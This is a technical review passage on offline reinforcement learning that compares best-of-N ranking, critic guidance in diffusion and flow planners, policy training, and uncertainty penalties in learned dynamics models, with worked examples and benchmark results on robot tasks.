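The apparent advantage is the winner's score minus the average score of the candidates. It would rise with the number of candidates for any critic, including a perfect one. For normally distributed scores, the expected advantage grows by a factor of 1.38 from 4 candidates to 8, and by 1.72 from 4 to 16. The measured factors, averaged over the four suites, are 1.42 and 1.74, about what ordinary sampling predicts. Kim and colleagues call rising advantage combined with falling success a characteristic signature of over-optimisation, but only the fall in success shows that something is wrong.

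The same method did not cause a similar drop in the other robot models tested. For SmolVLA, a smaller model, ranking changed success on the four standard LIBERO suites by +1.4, +1.0, −0.4 and 0.0 points. For π0.5, tested on kitchen tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, success rose from 44.0% to 45.6%. These figures use whichever of N = 4, 8 and 16 did best on each suite, so they are slightly optimistic. With 500 episodes per LIBERO suite, the standard error of each success rate is about two points. Ranking had no clear effect on either model, though some values of N may have done worse than the ones reported.

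### Rare fatal actions cannot explain the collapse

Kim and colleagues attribute the collapse to the critic's errors on unusual actions. They argue that as N grows, the selected chunk is more likely to be one that the robot model rarely produces and the critic overrates.

In the simplest version of this explanation, a few candidates are fatal to the episode and all others are harmless. Let e_t be the probability that a sample at decision t is fatal. Without ranking, the episode succeeds with probability

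(1 − e_1)(1 − e_2)(1 − e_3) …

The worst possible critic would choose a fatal candidate whenever one was available. If each of four candidates at decision t is fatal with probability e_t, that decision is safe with probability (1 − e_t)⁴, so the whole episode succeeds with the fourth power of its unranked probability. MolmoAct2 succeeded 97.2% of the time on the clean condition without ranking, so even this critic could not reduce its success rate below 0.972⁴, or about 89%. Averaging over tasks of unequal difficulty can only raise this lower limit.

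| Condition | No ranking | Lowest possible at N = 4 | Measured at N = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 97.2% | 89.3% | 8.2% |
| Semantic | 97.2% | 89.3% | 6.5% |
| Object | 83.5% | 48.6% | 2.0% |
| Environment | 74.0% | 30.0% | 3.8% |
| Position | 23.0% | 0.3% | 1.2% |

Only the Position result could be explained entirely by candidates that are fatal on their own. In each of the other conditions, some failures must involve choices that would have been harmless on their own. In the clean and semantic conditions, at least 88% of failures do.

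A critic with meaningless scores would not cause this drop either, because it would in effect pick actions at random, and success would stay at 97%. If the scores cause the drop, they must consistently favour actions that lead to failure.

### Small deviations that add up

One possibility is that each choice pushes the robot slightly in the same wrong direction. Suppose an episode takes 20 decisions, each candidate chunk shifts the gripper sideways by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 mm, and the task fails if the total shift exceeds 10 mm. Without ranking, the shifts mostly cancel, and 97.5% of episodes succeed. Now suppose the critic's scores have a correlation of 0.75 with leftward shift. The highest-scoring of four chunks then moves the gripper left by 0.77 mm on average. After 20 decisions the total shift averages about 15 mm, and only about 7% of episodes succeed.

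No candidate in this example is unusual or would cause failure on its own. At a single decision, best-of-4 can make an action at most four times as likely as it was under the generator, but over 20 decisions it can make a particular sequence of actions up to 4²⁰ (about a trillion) times as likely. The robot can therefore end up in situations that the generator alone would almost never have reached. The same accumulation produced the gain on Cube-Double, but there the critic gave higher scores to actions that led towards the goal.

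The example leaves out correction. The robot sees the scene again before each chunk, and a policy that steers back towards the usual path would undo some of the drift. But a policy trained by imitation may not have learned to steer back once it is far from its training data.

In *VGAS*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) also blame compounding drift for a milder failure. They fine-tuned SmolVLA on only five demonstrations per task and ranked its action chunks with an ordinary bootstrapped critic. Average success on LIBERO was 37.9% with ranking and 39.8% without it. The difference is small, and they did not measure the drift.

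It is less clear why the critic for MolmoAct2 would give harmful actions higher values. Kim and colleagues checked their critics by comparing values across recorded attempts in LIBERO. Successful attempts received higher values than failed ones, and the values rose as a successful attempt progressed. But this check compares different situations, while best-of-N compares different actions in the same situation. A critic could pass the check if its values tracked how much of the task was done, even if they didn't show which action was better. MolmoAct2 may also have succeeded too often to provide good training data, since a model that rarely fails on a task produces few examples of the actions that cause failure.

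### Other possible causes

Successive choices could also be inconsistent. Suppose a robot arm can grasp an object from the left or the right, and 10% of samples approach from the right. With four candidates, at least one approaches from the right 34% of the time. If the critic's preference changes from one decision to the next, the arm could keep switching sides and never complete either grasp. The unranked model also draws a new sample at every decision, so occasional switching can't be very harmful, but ranking could make switching much more frequent. None of these studies tests this explanation.

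A fault in the experiment could also explain the result. Kim and colleagues confirmed that they had loaded the right critic, combined the ensemble correctly, chosen the highest score rather than the lowest, and sampled the candidates independently. The same critic gave small gains when they used it for guidance, so it is less likely to be badly broken. These checks don't rule out other mistakes, such as an error in how the program passes the winning chunk to the robot.

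A random control like Lin and colleagues' would help identify the cause of the collapse. If MolmoAct2 still succeeded about 97% of the time when it executed one of four candidates at random, the problem would be in the ranking, not in the sampling or execution code. Kim and colleagues do not report such a run. Until someone does, or reproduces the collapse independently, it is risky to treat 4.3% as typical of the effect of a critic that ranks candidates badly.

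### When more candidates keep helping

*Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering* (Singh, 2026) compared several critics on the same sets of candidates, in a problem simple enough to calculate the true value of every action. An agent makes one move in a plane, and the move's value is the negative of the agent's distance from the goal afterwards. The best move and all moves in the dataset lie within a disk, but 71% of the candidates lie outside it.

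Three of the critics used contrastive training, which teaches a network to distinguish goals that the recorded agent later reached from unrelated goals. The fourth was a bootstrapped Q-function. Singh measured each critic's *regret*, the difference in true value between the best candidate and the chosen one. With 256 candidates, average regret was 0.08 for the bootstrapped critic and between 0.64 and 0.98 for the contrastive critics, compared with 0.57 for choosing at random. As the number of candidates grew, the contrastive critics chose actions with higher scores but lower true values, while the bootstrapped critic's choices stayed close to the best available action.

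Because the candidates were the same, whether a larger N helped or hurt depended only on the critic. The test is harsher than usual, though, because most of the candidates fell outside the data, which would not happen with a generator that imitates the data.

Singh also tested the critics on OGBench tasks. They matched goals to actions almost perfectly, scoring 0.96 to 1.00 on a measure where 0.5 is chance. But in PointMaze, where the agent is a point moving through a maze, the contrastive critics' rankings of 64 candidate actions agreed only weakly with those of separately trained value functions. Their agreement was at most 0.41, compared with 0.90 for the bootstrapped critic, on a scale where 0 is no agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The comparison somewhat favours the bootstrapped critic because the reference rankings also came from value learning.

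When Singh executed the chosen actions in the simulator, the differences nearly disappeared. The bootstrapped critic improved the average return by 0.012 over a random choice, and the best contrastive critic by 0.007. But this test changed only one action and then let the same policy finish every episode. If the large effects in the other experiments come from repeating a choice many times, a single choice should make little difference.

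Xu and colleagues turned a small loss into a gain by training the critic to give lower values to action chunks further from the demonstrated one, with a penalty that grew as the square of the distance. Success on the LIBERO-Goal suite then rose from 52.0% at N = 1 to 60.2%, 60.6% and 61.2% at N = 4, 8 and 16. Nearly all of the gain came from the first four candidates.

The critic may be hard to exploit because it relies mostly on resemblance to the demonstrations. The full method averaged 49.0% over the four suites. Removing the distance training lowered this to 36.4%, below the unranked policy's 39.8%, while removing the reward-based training lowered it only to 45.5%. Best-of-N was therefore mainly selecting more accurate imitations, which is useful after only five demonstrations but would not help much in outperforming the demonstrator.

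Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEM*, use a much larger N of 1,024 on D4RL tasks, which they chose because performance had levelled off by that point. To avoid overrated actions from outside the dataset, their ranking subtracts a penalty when an ensemble of critics disagrees about an action and adds a bonus for actions that are more common in the dataset than the other candidates. Their result applies to this combined score and does not show that an ordinary critic could safely rank a thousand candidates.

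More candidates cannot hurt if the ranking is perfect. *RoboMonkey* (2025) tested this limit by sampling 10,000 actions for each recorded situation and always choosing the one closest to the recorded action. The remaining error kept shrinking as the sample grew, often following an exponentiated power law. With more than 100 samples, even uniformly random actions came closer than the single preferred output of OpenVLA, a robot model. This shows that the candidates include good actions, but a real agent has no recorded action to compare them with. The experiment also measured distance from the recorded action rather than success at the task.

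Other robot studies report gains from ranking candidates with imperfect scores. *DiVeR* (2026) concentrates the critic's training on situations where the choice of action matters most, and improves success by up to 13.6% over a single sample. *Verifier-free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) replaces the separate critic with a confidence measure from the robot model itself, and reports consistent improvements in simulation and on real robots. Both compare best-of-N with a single sample, so their results show that ranking can help at the chosen N, but not how performance changes as N grows.

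A larger N also does not guarantee success on very hard tasks. *Entropy-Regularized Adjoint Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ghanem and Ghogho, 2026) compares 17 methods on two difficult OGBench domains with sparse rewards. IFQL, which relies on best-of-N, averaged about 0% success, but 12 of the 17 methods averaged 4% or less, so the failure is not specific to ranking. The comparison does not show whether IFQL's candidates lacked good actions or its critic failed to pick them out. More samples could help in the first case, but in the second they might only create more chances for a bad choice.

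## Is it safer to rank finished plans, steer their generation, or train a policy?

Ranking can only use the critic to choose among plans that the generator has produced, so it needs many candidates when good plans are rare. Guidance, which Diffuser uses, steers each plan with the critic as it is generated. Policy training uses the critic to change the generator's weights so that it proposes high-scoring actions from the start. Guidance and policy training can both reach plans that ranking would almost never find, but they can also move further from the recorded data, and the critic is least reliable far from that data.

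### How far each method moves from the generator

Let p(τ) be the probability that the generator produces plan τ, and J(τ) the critic's score. Guidance aims to sample plans with probability proportional to

p(τ) · exp(J(τ) / β)

The temperature β controls how much the score matters. At a high β the generator is almost unchanged, and lowering β concentrates the samples on the highest scores. *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same formula for single actions. The formula is the known solution to the trade-off between getting a high return and staying close to the generator.

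Like ranking, perfect guidance would never return a plan that the generator cannot produce, because the product is zero whenever p(τ) is zero. But guidance can favor rare plans much more strongly. Choosing the best of N can make a plan at most N times as likely as it was before, while the exponential has no such limit.

Suppose scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The best of 50 plans then has an average score of 2.25, and exact guidance reaches the same average with β = 0.44. Suppose also that one plan in a million is infeasible and that the critic gives it a score of 6. The best-of-50 planner chooses such a plan in at most one decision in 20,000, while the guided planner produces one in about 5.5% of decisions, or about a thousand times as often.

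Policy training usually maximises the critic's score of the policy's own actions, minus a penalty for departing from the recorded ones. If the critic is fixed, the policy can learn to choose actions the critic overrates, but it cannot make the critic's errors worse. The risk is greater when the two learn together and the critic's targets use the policy's actions. The policy becomes more likely to choose an overrated action, the critic uses that action's inflated value to update earlier states, and the policy then learns to choose actions that lead to those states too.

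### Why guidance errs midway

At each denoising step, guidance adds a multiple of the critic's gradient, the direction in which the critic's score rises fastest. But the critic was trained only on finished samples, and samples at intermediate steps are still partly noise.

Zhou and colleagues compared several ways around this problem. The simplest is to ignore it and take the gradient at the noisy sample. In a one-dimensional example with a known best action, this led to the wrong action at every guidance strength they tried. A more principled option is to run the remaining steps, score the finished action and differentiate back through those steps, but small changes in the noisy sample then caused large changes in the gradient.

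Their own method, Q-Guided Flow (QGF), jumps to the end in a single step. Let t run from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a finished action, and let v be the velocity that the flow model predicts for the noisy action a_t. The estimate of the finished action is

â = a_t + (1 − t) v(a_t, t)

QGF takes the critic's gradient at â and adds a multiple of it to the velocity.

For a well-trained flow model, â is the average of the finished samples that a_t could still become, and an average of good plans can be a bad plan. Suppose the recorded routes pass a pillar equally often on the left, at position −1, and on the right, at +1. At t = 0 the sample could still end up on either side, so the estimate is 0, which is inside the pillar. At t = 0.3, a sample at position 0.3 has an estimate of 0.18, which is still inside. If the critic overrates shortcuts, its gradient there points towards the middle, and guidance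 pushes the route into the pillar just when it should be settling on a side. Later estimates are close to −1 or +1, where the critic has data, but by then the side is mostly decided.

Across 20 OGBench tasks, using the critic's gradient at the noisy sample produced the highest critic scores of any gradient method that Zhou and colleagues tested, but the agent performed poorly. They attribute this to the method exploiting the critic with actions outside the data. A planner can therefore over-optimise without comparing any candidates. QGF also did better than versions that computed the finished action or its derivative more exactly. Those versions were more sensitive to noise, and a steady gradient was apparently more useful than an exact one.

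Some error would remain even if every network were perfect. *DPDP* (An and Zhou, 2026) combines a diffusion planner with a policy trained against a critic. It notes that multiplying two distributions and then adding noise gives a different result from adding noise to each and then multiplying, so adding the two models' denoising directions does not generally produce the right intermediate distributions. One corrective step at each noise level improved results on every group of tasks, though taking more steps lowered the return on AntMaze.

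Guidance can also produce infeasible plans when the score is correct. Jeon, Min and Park (2025), in *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner*, used a hand-written objective to steer Diffuser through a maze to collect gold placed away from the shortest route. Guided paths through an added intermediate goal were often roundabout or impossible. The best guidance strength depended on how far the gold was from the usual route, so a setting that worked for one goal could be wrong for another in the same maze. These results fit Lee and Choi's view that inaccurate guidance causes most of the infeasible plans in diffusion planning.

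### Selection and guidance in diffusion planners

Lu and colleagues ran the largest comparison for whole plans, a 6,000-model study that tested selection against two kinds of guidance. *Classifier guidance* follows the gradient of a learned return predictor. *Classifier-free guidance* trains the generator to take a desired return as an extra input and then requests a high one, so it needs no critic gradient. Selection among unguided samples worked best overall, though classifier-free guidance was slightly ahead on Franka Kitchen, a set of robot-arm tasks.

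Lu and colleagues suggest that selection performs best when the recordings contain many near-optimal trajectories. In their Maze2D and AntMaze data, many trajectories had close to the highest return, while most of those in Kitchen were well below it. Sampling arithmetic supports this explanation. If 5% of the generator's plans are excellent, 50 samples have a 92% chance of including at least one. If only one plan in a thousand is excellent, that chance falls to 5%, and the planner would need about 2,300 samples to raise it to 90%. Guidance can make excellent plans more common without requiring the planner to draw thousands of samples.

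The evidence for this hypothesis is weak because it rests on one exception among three groups of tasks. The AntMaze return figures leave out every failed trajectory, which makes the data look better than they are. Lu and colleagues first searched for the best overall design, which used selection, and then changed one component at a time. The other settings had therefore been chosen to work well with selection, and guidance might have done better with different ones. The Kitchen result is also little evidence about critic gradients, since the best method there does not use them.

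### One critic used in three ways

Kim and colleagues, who reported MolmoAct2's collapse under best-of-N, also used the same critics for guidance and fine-tuning. Their guidance methods were QGF and their own Adjoint Guidance Flow (AGF), which trains a small network to predict the gradient carried back through all the remaining denoising steps. The table shows average success rates.

| Robot model and benchmark | No critic | Best-of-N | QGF | AGF | Fine-tuning |
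|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, LIBERO | 67.9% | 68.4% | 70.8% | 71.5% | 72.7% |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 44.0% | 45.6% | 46.3% | 46.6% | 45.8% |
| MolmoAct2, LIBERO-Pro | 75.0% | 4.3% | 76.1% | 76.2% | 56.3% |

Guidance was the only approach that did not lower average success on any model. Its gain on MolmoAct2 was small but probably real. In paired episodes, AGF improved success by 1.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 1.9). Fine-tuning was best on SmolVLA but much worse than using no critic on MolmoAct2. It had the same training time as AGF, and Kim and colleagues suggest that a model of MolmoAct2's size needs extra measures to keep training stable, so a longer or more careful run might not fail.

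They attribute the difference between guidance and ranking to the size of the change, since guidance makes only local corrections to an action the model was already producing. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the previous section showed that a few bad candidates cannot account for the whole collapse under ranking.

The comparison also included gentler settings for guidance than for ranking. Kim and colleagues tried guidance strengths from 0.25 to 4, and for QGF on MolmoAct2, 0.25 was best on two of the four suites. The weakest ranking they tried was N = 4. A run with N = 2, or a full set of results for strong guidance on MolmoAct2, would show whether the method or the amount of optimisation made the difference.

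The table uses the best guidance strength for each suite, chosen on the same episodes. Kim and colleagues also tested each task with the strength that worked best on the other tasks in its suite. QGF's average on SmolVLA fell from 70.8% to 68.5%, leaving only 0.6 points of its 2.9-point gain. AGF averaged 70.7%, keeping most of its gain. On a real robot arm, with strengths carried over from simulation, AGF raised success from 66.7% to 84.0% over 75 episodes, while QGF reached 68.0%.

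AGF learns a smoothed version of the kind of gradient that Zhou and colleagues found too erratic. This suggests that the main problem with differentiating through the remaining steps was noise. The real-robot result is weaker evidence for this because the two methods also used different strengths.

### What policy training gains and risks

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, argued that a poor method of turning a critic into a policy often limits performance more than the critic does. They trained each critic and then used it in three ways. The first, weighted cloning, copies the recorded actions, with more weight on those the critic scores higher. The second, a constrained policy gradient, shifts the policy's actions toward higher critic scores, with a penalty for leaving the data. The third was best-of-N.

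Park and colleagues found that the policy gradient matched or beat weighted cloning in 15 of 16 combinations of task and critic. It beat best-of-N in 13, tied in two and lost in one. The differences were largest on datasets collected by exploratory policies. On one such dataset, for a simulated walking robot, the policy gradient scored 191, best-of-N 140 and weighted cloning 99. They explain that weighted cloning can only produce actions within the range spanned by the recorded ones, while a policy gradient can extrapolate beyond them.

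The same freedom lets an optimiser exploit a critic. It probably helped here because exploratory data cover many different actions, so the critic had evidence about more of the actions the policy could choose. The critics were also fixed before policy training began, so their errors could not feed back into their own training. Park and colleagues tuned each method separately for every setting, so the comparison shows what each can achieve when someone can test it in the environment.

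Moving the finished action a small step along the critic's gradient when the agent acts brought further gains. Zhou and colleagues later found that guidance throughout denoising worked better than such steps at the end. When every method used the same critic, QGF also did slightly better than the best of five methods that train a policy, and it benefited more from larger networks. When they increased the model size from 0.8 to 3.2 million parameters on one group of tasks, QGF's performance nearly quadrupled, while that of QAM, which trains a policy, did not improve.

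Lin and colleagues build on Park and colleagues' work but, unlike them, recommend leaving the generator alone and ranking its samples. With a critic from implicit Q-learning, ranking averaged 68.5% success over 30 tasks, compared with 47.9% for a policy trained against the critic. With their transitive critic, ranking averaged 57.0%, compared with 51.3% for a policy trained by gradient.

These gaps overstate the advantage of a frozen generator, because the ranking results use the best N for each task and no comparable setting was selected for the trained policies. On Puzzle-4x4, ranking the trained policy's samples removed most of the gap, and the rest could be noise, so the gain there came mainly from ranking rather than from freezing the generator.

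Lin and colleagues also measured how far policies moved during training. They trained three diffusion policies from the same starting weights on AntSoccer, an OGBench task in which a four-legged robot moves a ball to a goal. They reduced the actions to two dimensions and drew a region meant to contain 95% of the actions of a policy trained only by cloning. In practice, 6.8% of the cloned policy's actions fell outside the region, close to the expected 5%, compared with 31.3% for a policy trained by CRR, a form of weighted cloning, and 16.8% for one trained by TD3, which trains the policy directly to raise the critic's score. The critics scored the actions outside the region higher than those inside.

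This is direct evidence that critic-trained policies drift towards actions their critics score highly, but it does not show that the drift was harmful. Lin and colleagues state that the region is not a formal test of whether an action is out-of-distribution. An action that appears in the recordings can still lie outside the region if the cloned policy rarely takes it. CRR had the largest share, 31.3%, even though it learns by copying recorded actions. Part of that share may come from CRR favouring rare but good actions, as it is designed to. CRR's critic also used layer normalisation and TD3's did not, so comparing the two figures cannot establish which objective causes more drift.

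### Combining the methods

Diffusion-DICE (Mao et al., 2024) combines guidance with ranking. It guides the generator, draws several actions and executes the one with the highest Q-value. The guidance uses a learned weight w(a | s), the ratio of an action's probability under the improved policy to its probability under the behaviour policy. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) corrected the original claim that the method learns a ratio for how often the agent visits states and actions, when it learns only the ratio for actions. The formula for the improved policy still holds, and the later paper adopted the same guide-then-select procedure.

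With weights like these, guidance can avoid the problem with the pillar. Exact guidance for a noisy sample depends on the average weight of the finished actions it could become, while QGF uses the critic's value at the average of those actions. Averaging the weights of the left and right routes doesn't require scoring the route through the middle. According to *Diffusion Self-Weighted Guidance for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an earlier exact method had to score extra sampled actions that might not be in the dataset, while Diffusion-DICE trains its guidance on recorded actions alone. The 2025 paper's own method gives exact guidance without a special training objective. Exact guidance can still be wrong if the weights are wrong, and Diffusion-DICE still makes its final selection with a Q-function that may overrate some candidates.

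A few guided candidates can replace many unguided ones. Zhou and colleagues found that a single guided sample did better than the best of four unguided samples and slightly worse than the best of 16. The best of four guided samples matched the best of 16 unguided ones. But needing fewer samples doesn't necessarily reduce over-optimisation, because the planner now uses the critic twice, first to guide the samples and then to rank them.

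In An and Zhou's method, a planner chooses the next state, and a critic-trained policy influences which action the agent takes to reach it. They multiply each action's probability under the inverse dynamics model by the ratio of its probability under the critic-trained policy to its probability under a behavior-cloned policy. The better of their two versions raised the planner's average score from 81.2 to 85.7 on AntMaze and from 159.5 to 168.9 on Maze2D. Ranking actions sampled from the inverse dynamics model by Q-value gave only modest gains on Maze2D.

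### Which conditions favour which method

Ranking is the safer first choice when the generator often produces good plans. It limits how much more likely any rare mistake can become in one decision, and the planner can inspect each finished plan before acting on it. But MolmoAct2's collapse shows that this limit does not protect a whole episode if the critic repeatedly scores the wrong action highest. Ranking N plans also takes N full runs of the generator. MolmoAct2 needed about 640 milliseconds to generate one action chunk on the real robot, and QGF added only 31 milliseconds, so guidance takes much less compute than ranking when the generator is large.

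Guidance is more attractive when good plans are rare and the critic is accurate near the samples it has to correct. Guidance strength needs more careful tuning than N, because guidance can push a plan away from the training data even when its objective is correct. Like N, the strength can be changed without retraining, so an operator who sees performance fall can reduce it. But a policy that has learned the critic's errors must be retrained or replaced.

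Policy training works best when the data cover a wide range of actions and the task depends more on quick reactions than on a long route. An and Zhou compared a critic-trained diffusion policy with a version of Diffusion Veteran, a planner that generates and ranks plans. On walking and running tasks, where every step earns a reward, the policy averaged 88.8 and the planner 83.4. The policy scored 81.4 on AntMaze and 158.2 on Maze2D, compared with 81.2 and 159.5 for the planner. The two agents also used different critics, which may explain part of the gap on walking and running. A trained policy is least safe when it learns together with its critic from narrow data, because each can reinforce the other's mistakes and there is no new data to correct them.

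## Does penalising uncertainty in a learned dynamics model help?

The planners covered so far sample whole trajectories from a generator. The older approach learns a one-step model of the dynamics, T̂(s′ | s, a), and uses it as a simulator. Starting from a real state, the agent chooses an action, takes the model's prediction as the next state, and repeats. This produces an imagined trajectory, or *rollout*. The agent can rank rollouts before each action or train a policy and a critic on them in advance, as most of the methods below do.

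With a learned dynamics model, the optimiser can exploit two learned functions, the model and the critic. If the model predicts that the ball passes through a wall, the rollout continues on the far side, and even a critic with accurate values for that side will give the plan a high score. Nothing in the rollout looks infeasible, because the model produced every transition in it.

In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) trained policies for four simulated robots inside a learned model with no safeguard against its errors. On three of the robots, the real return rose at first and then dropped after a few hundred updates. Before the drop, the policies often did as well as the best offline algorithms that used no dynamics model. The learned model was therefore useful as long as the optimiser did not exploit its errors.

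### A lower bound on the true return

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, proposed subtracting a penalty from the reward at every imagined step:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

Here u estimates the model's error for action a in state s, and λ sets how heavily to penalise that error. If u never underestimates the error, a policy's penalised return in the model is a lower bound on its return in the real environment.

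To see why, let η(π) be the expected return of policy π in the real environment and η̂(π) its expected return in the model, with the same reward function in both. Imagine that the first j transitions follow the model and all later ones follow the real environment. With j = 0 the return is η(π), and as j grows it approaches η̂(π). Raising j by one changes a single transition, which now leads to the model's predicted state instead of the real one. The return changes by the discounted difference in true value between those two states:

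G(s, a) = E[V(s′) under T̂] − E[V(s′) under T]

Adding up the changes for all j gives

η̂(π) − η(π) = γ Σ_t γ^t E[G(s_t, a_t)]

where the states and actions come from rollouts in the model. The agent can generate those rollouts without touching the real environment, so the only unknown quantity is G.

If no reward is larger than r_max in size, no true value is larger than r_max / (1 − γ). It follows that

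|G(s, a)| ≤ r_max / (1 − γ) · D(s, a)

where D is the total variation distance between the predicted and the real distribution of next states. On the scale used here, D is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they never overlap. Now suppose that u(s, a) is at least D(s, a) everywhere, and set λ = γ r_max / (1 − γ). Then

η(π) ≥ Σ_t γ^t E[r(s_t, a_t) − λ u(s_t, a_t)]

Yu and colleagues also show that the policy maximising this penalised return has a true return of at least η(π) − 2λ ε(π) for every other policy π, where ε(π) is the total discounted u along π's rollouts. The factor of 2 arises because the model may underestimate π's return by up to λ ε(π), and the penalty subtracts another λ ε(π). The model should be fairly accurate where the behaviour policy went, so the learned policy's return should be at worst slightly below the behaviour policy's.

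The bound is very conservative. With r_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, λ is 99, so an error of 0.01 lowers the reward by about as much as the most a single step can earn. In a deterministic maze, D is 0 if the predicted position is exactly right and 2 if it is off by any amount. Yu and colleagues give an alternative that multiplies the distance between the predicted and real next states by a limit on how steeply the true value can change with position. That limit is very large near a thin wall, because two points on opposite sides can be almost touching but a hundred steps apart.

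### The error estimate nobody has

The guarantee requires u to be at least as large as the model's error for every state and action. Held-out recordings cannot confirm this for actions that nobody recorded, which is where the bound matters most. Yu and colleagues assume that u meets this requirement, but in practice they use a heuristic that is not proven to meet it.

MOPO's heuristic uses an *ensemble*, several networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Each network outputs an average next state and a standard deviation around it, and MOPO takes the largest standard deviation that any network predicts. This measures how noisy a network predicts the outcome to be, not how much the networks differ. Today the usual choice is *ensemble disagreement*, the spread between the networks' average predictions, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes MOPO-style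 penalties in those terms. Training pushes the networks towards the same predictions where there are data. Elsewhere each network extrapolates in its own way, so a large spread suggests that the data do not determine the answer. The networks can also extrapolate alike and be wrong, so a small spread does not show that their predictions are accurate.

The heuristic still helped. On 12 D4RL datasets for simulated running and walking robots, MOPO's average score was 36.7, compared with 23.5 for the same algorithm without the penalty. The penalty raised the score on 11 datasets and lowered it on one, from 56.0 to 23.7. Its largest effect was on a task that rewarded a four-legged robot for running at a 30-degree angle, although the recordings were of it running straight ahead. The return was 2,531 with the penalty and 14 without it, while the best recorded episode had a return of 2,312.

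### Ending the rollout instead

Kidambi and colleagues' method, MOReL, divides all state-action pairs into known and unknown. When a rollout reaches an unknown pair, it moves to an extra state called HALT, stays there, and receives a large negative reward at every remaining step. In theory, a pair counts as known only if the model's error there is guaranteed to be below a limit. That guarantee requires the same unavailable information as MOPO's bound. In practice, MOReL compares the predictions of four networks and halts the rollout if any two differ by more than a chosen threshold.

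*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) contrasts MOReL's truncation with MOPO's negative bonuses. Yu and colleagues suggest that the softer penalty may have an advantage because it allows a plan to take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states, which truncation rules out. In Kidambi and colleagues' analysis, one term in the bound on the loss depends on how soon the best policy would enter unknown states. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, this term is 73 if the best policy gets there after 100 steps, but only 1.3 if it gets there after 500.

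The negative reward in HALT matters too. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a variant that ends flagged rollouts with zero reward from then on. Zero is a poor outcome if ordinary steps give positive rewards. In a maze that gives a reward of −1 per step, ending early would be the best outcome. A rollout that ended after one step would score −1, while a 100-step route to the goal would score −63. With a reward of −1 at every step in HALT, the early ending would score about −100.

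MOReL averaged 64.4 on the 12 D4RL datasets, far above MOPO's published average. This does not show that halting is better than a soft penalty, because the two methods used different policy optimisers and MOReL was tested on a newer version of the datasets, which contains better-performing trajectories.

### A penalty that works, and one that cannot

Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, with γ = 0.99. A detour around a wall takes 100 steps, for a return of 0.37. A rollout through the wall takes 20 steps, for a return of 0.83. The ball pushes against the wall on the tenth step of that rollout. Three of five networks predict that it lands 0.3 units further on, beyond the wall, and two predict that it stays where it is. The standard deviation of the five predictions is 0.147, compared with 0.0002 on ordinary steps.

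With λ = 5, the penalty for the crossing is 0.67 after discounting. The penalty for each ordinary step is 0.001, which adds up to 0.06 on the detour and 0.02 on the route through the wall. The detour therefore now ranks above the route through the wall. If instead all five networks predict that the ball passes through, the crossing is penalised like an ordinary step and the penalty has almost no effect.

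| Plan | No penalty | λ = 5, predictions differ | λ = 5, all five wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Through the wall | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.81 |

Even when the predictions differ, λ has to be between about 3.7 and 29. Below that range, the route through the wall still scores higher than the detour. Above it, the detour's score is negative, and if the networks' predictions for a ball at rest are identical, the highest-scoring plan is to do nothing. When all five networks are wrong, a larger λ makes matters worse, because the detour has more steps and each one is penalised. At λ = 20, the detour scores 0.12 and the route through the wall scores 0.75.

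Park and Lee (2024), in *Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Lower Expectile Q-Learning*, ran into this problem in AntMaze. In parts of the medium-sized mazes, only a thin wall separates two corridors, and every network in their ensemble predicted that the robot could walk through it, so the agent planned fast routes that were physically impossible. It succeeded 59% and 46% of the time on the two medium datasets, with standard deviations of 33 and 23 percentage points between training runs.

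Park and Lee suggest better models or a larger ensemble. More networks would help if their errors were independent. But if the error arises because the recordings never show the walls, additional networks would probably repeat it.

### Which measures track the model's errors?

In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) compared six uncertainty measures with the real errors of learned dynamics models. They first tested each model on data recorded from other policies. For a harder test, they trained policies in the model without an uncertainty penalty, selected the ones whose returns the model overestimated most, and replayed their imagined steps in the real simulator. The table gives rank correlations between measure and error for five of the six measures, where 1 means the measure ranks all transitions correctly by error.

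| Uncertainty measure | HalfCheetah, other recordings | HalfCheetah, exploited rollouts | Hopper, other recordings | Hopper, exploited rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest difference between two networks (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
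| Divergence of one network from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The ensemble standard deviation combines the noise each network predicts with the spread between the networks' average predictions. It did best or nearly best throughout, but on HalfCheetah every useful measure became less reliable on rollouts where an optimiser had exploited the model, which are the ones a penalty has to work on.

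Lu, Ball and colleagues also tested how well the uncertainty measures detect the largest 1% of errors. The better measures reached an average precision of about 0.25, compared with about 0.01 for a random score. Any threshold like MOReL's would therefore still miss many bad transitions or flag many good ones.

The same tests showed that the measures respond more to model error than to distance from the recordings. This helps when a route crosses the middle of an open room, where no recorded trip went. If the model extrapolates correctly there and the networks agree, the route receives only a small penalty.

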